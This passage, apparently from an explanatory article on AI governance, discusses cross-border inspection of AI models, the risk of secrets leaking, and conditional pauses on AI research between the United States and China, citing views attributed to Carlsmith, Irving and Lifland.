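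Under an international version, a government might also suspect some inspectors of passing its secrets to a rival, since they would need to see how a model works to judge whether it is safe. Carlsmith thinks a domestic regulator could protect secrets reasonably well, as aviation and drug regulators already do. This would be much harder between the United States and China, particularly for whichever country was ahead, because it could lose its lead by sharing its methods.

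Irving would make release depend on what other developers do, and Lifland applies a similar idea to countries. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Such a condition would free a country from a limit that everyone else had abandoned. But it could end a useful pause too early, because somebody has to judge whether the other side is really cooperating. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.
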